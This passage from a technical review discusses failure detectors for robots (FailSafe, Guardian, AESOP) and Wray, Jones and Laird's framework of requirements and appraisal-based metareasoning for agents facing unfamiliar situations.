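After an alarm, SAFE stops the robot or calls a person, which is usually enough for an arm at a table. *FailSafe* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to diagnose the failure and produce corrective movements. It raised the success rates of two strong policies by 8 and 4 per cent. It checks only every ten steps, and the model's response time adds to that delay.

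*Guardian* (2025) trains a similar model on about 36,000 examples, made by altering successful runs so that they failed. Guardian improved success rates in simulation and on physical robots. Generating failures is easier than waiting for them, but someone still has to decide how to alter the runs.

### Requirements for unfamiliar situations

These detectors address only part of the problem that Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, describe. They call a situation "out of design scope" if it violates the assumptions behind an agent's design, and distinguish three kinds:

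| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of distribution | Experience with this combination of familiar features | A car trained at normal road speeds has to drive much faster than 100 mph |
| Out of designed-feature scope | A feature to represent something its sensors detect | A lane-following camera system has never encountered snow |
| Out of observation | A sensor that can detect the relevant difference | A car near a volcano can't distinguish lava from rock |

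The detectors above are most useful for the first two kinds. An embedding may register snow even if nobody gave the system a feature for it. But if lava and rock produce the same readings on every sensor, no calculation can separate them.

Wray and colleagues propose eight requirements for an agent that has to handle such situations:

1. It usually survives where a single failure could be catastrophic.
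2. It can act when it cannot undo the results.
3. It can manage long tasks with many, sometimes conflicting, objectives.
4. It can work with an incomplete view of the situation.
5. It can learn new strategies and change old ones.
6. It reacts quickly when necessary and thinks for longer when it has time.
7. It can respond to a situation the first time and continue its mission.
8. It improves after only a few similar experiences.

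They conclude that no existing approach meets all eight:

| Approach | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|
| Prepare broad knowledge in advance | The knowledge can't be complete in an open world |
| Learn a new model or replan | It may take too long, and the model may still be incomplete |
| Use a fixed fallback | It may abandon the mission, and the agent doesn't improve |
| Return to familiar states | The agent may be unable to get back to them |
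| Adapt slowly over many encounters | The agent may not survive the first one |
| Choose a response by the type of novelty | It ignores how much time is available |
| Replan, then use a fallback after a set time | The time limit may not suit the situation, and the agent doesn't improve |

These verdicts come from reasoning about each approach, not from tests, and some follow from the definitions. For example, a fallback that gives up the mission fails the seventh requirement even if it saves lives. The requirement to improve also conflicts with verification, because engineers can check a fixed controller such as Auto GCAS thoroughly but would have to repeat much of that work if it changed its behaviour after each emergency.

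AESOP resembles the last approach in the table, but it plans its movements around the time the LLM needs. It doesn't learn from the LLM's answers, so the same harmless keyboard can set off another alarm and another delay if it appears again.

Wray and colleagues' own proposal draws on appraisal theory, a branch of psychology that explains emotions as rapid evaluations of a situation. An agent would continually estimate general qualities of its situation, such as novelty, urgency, relevance to its goals and how much control it has. A second process, metareasoning, would use these estimates to choose how the agent decides what to do. The agent might take a quick protective action if a situation were new, urgent and threatening, but could investigate or make a new plan if it were new but not urgent.

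Choosing a method to fit the time available is sensible, and several failures in this field came from systems that did not do this. But urgency is hard to estimate in an unfamiliar situation. An agent's estimate of urgency could be wrong if its model omits the threat, as could CIRCA-II's estimate of the time before failure. The appraisals and the metareasoning would also need worst-case execution times, which the sixth requirement does not include.

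Wray and colleagues have not implemented the proposal. They leave open how to calculate each appraisal, how to match appraisals to ways of deciding, and whether the two processes should run in parallel with the agent's ordinary work or alternate with it. They also expect to need new methods for generating test situations of all three kinds, since a fair test must include something the agent's designers did not prepare it for.
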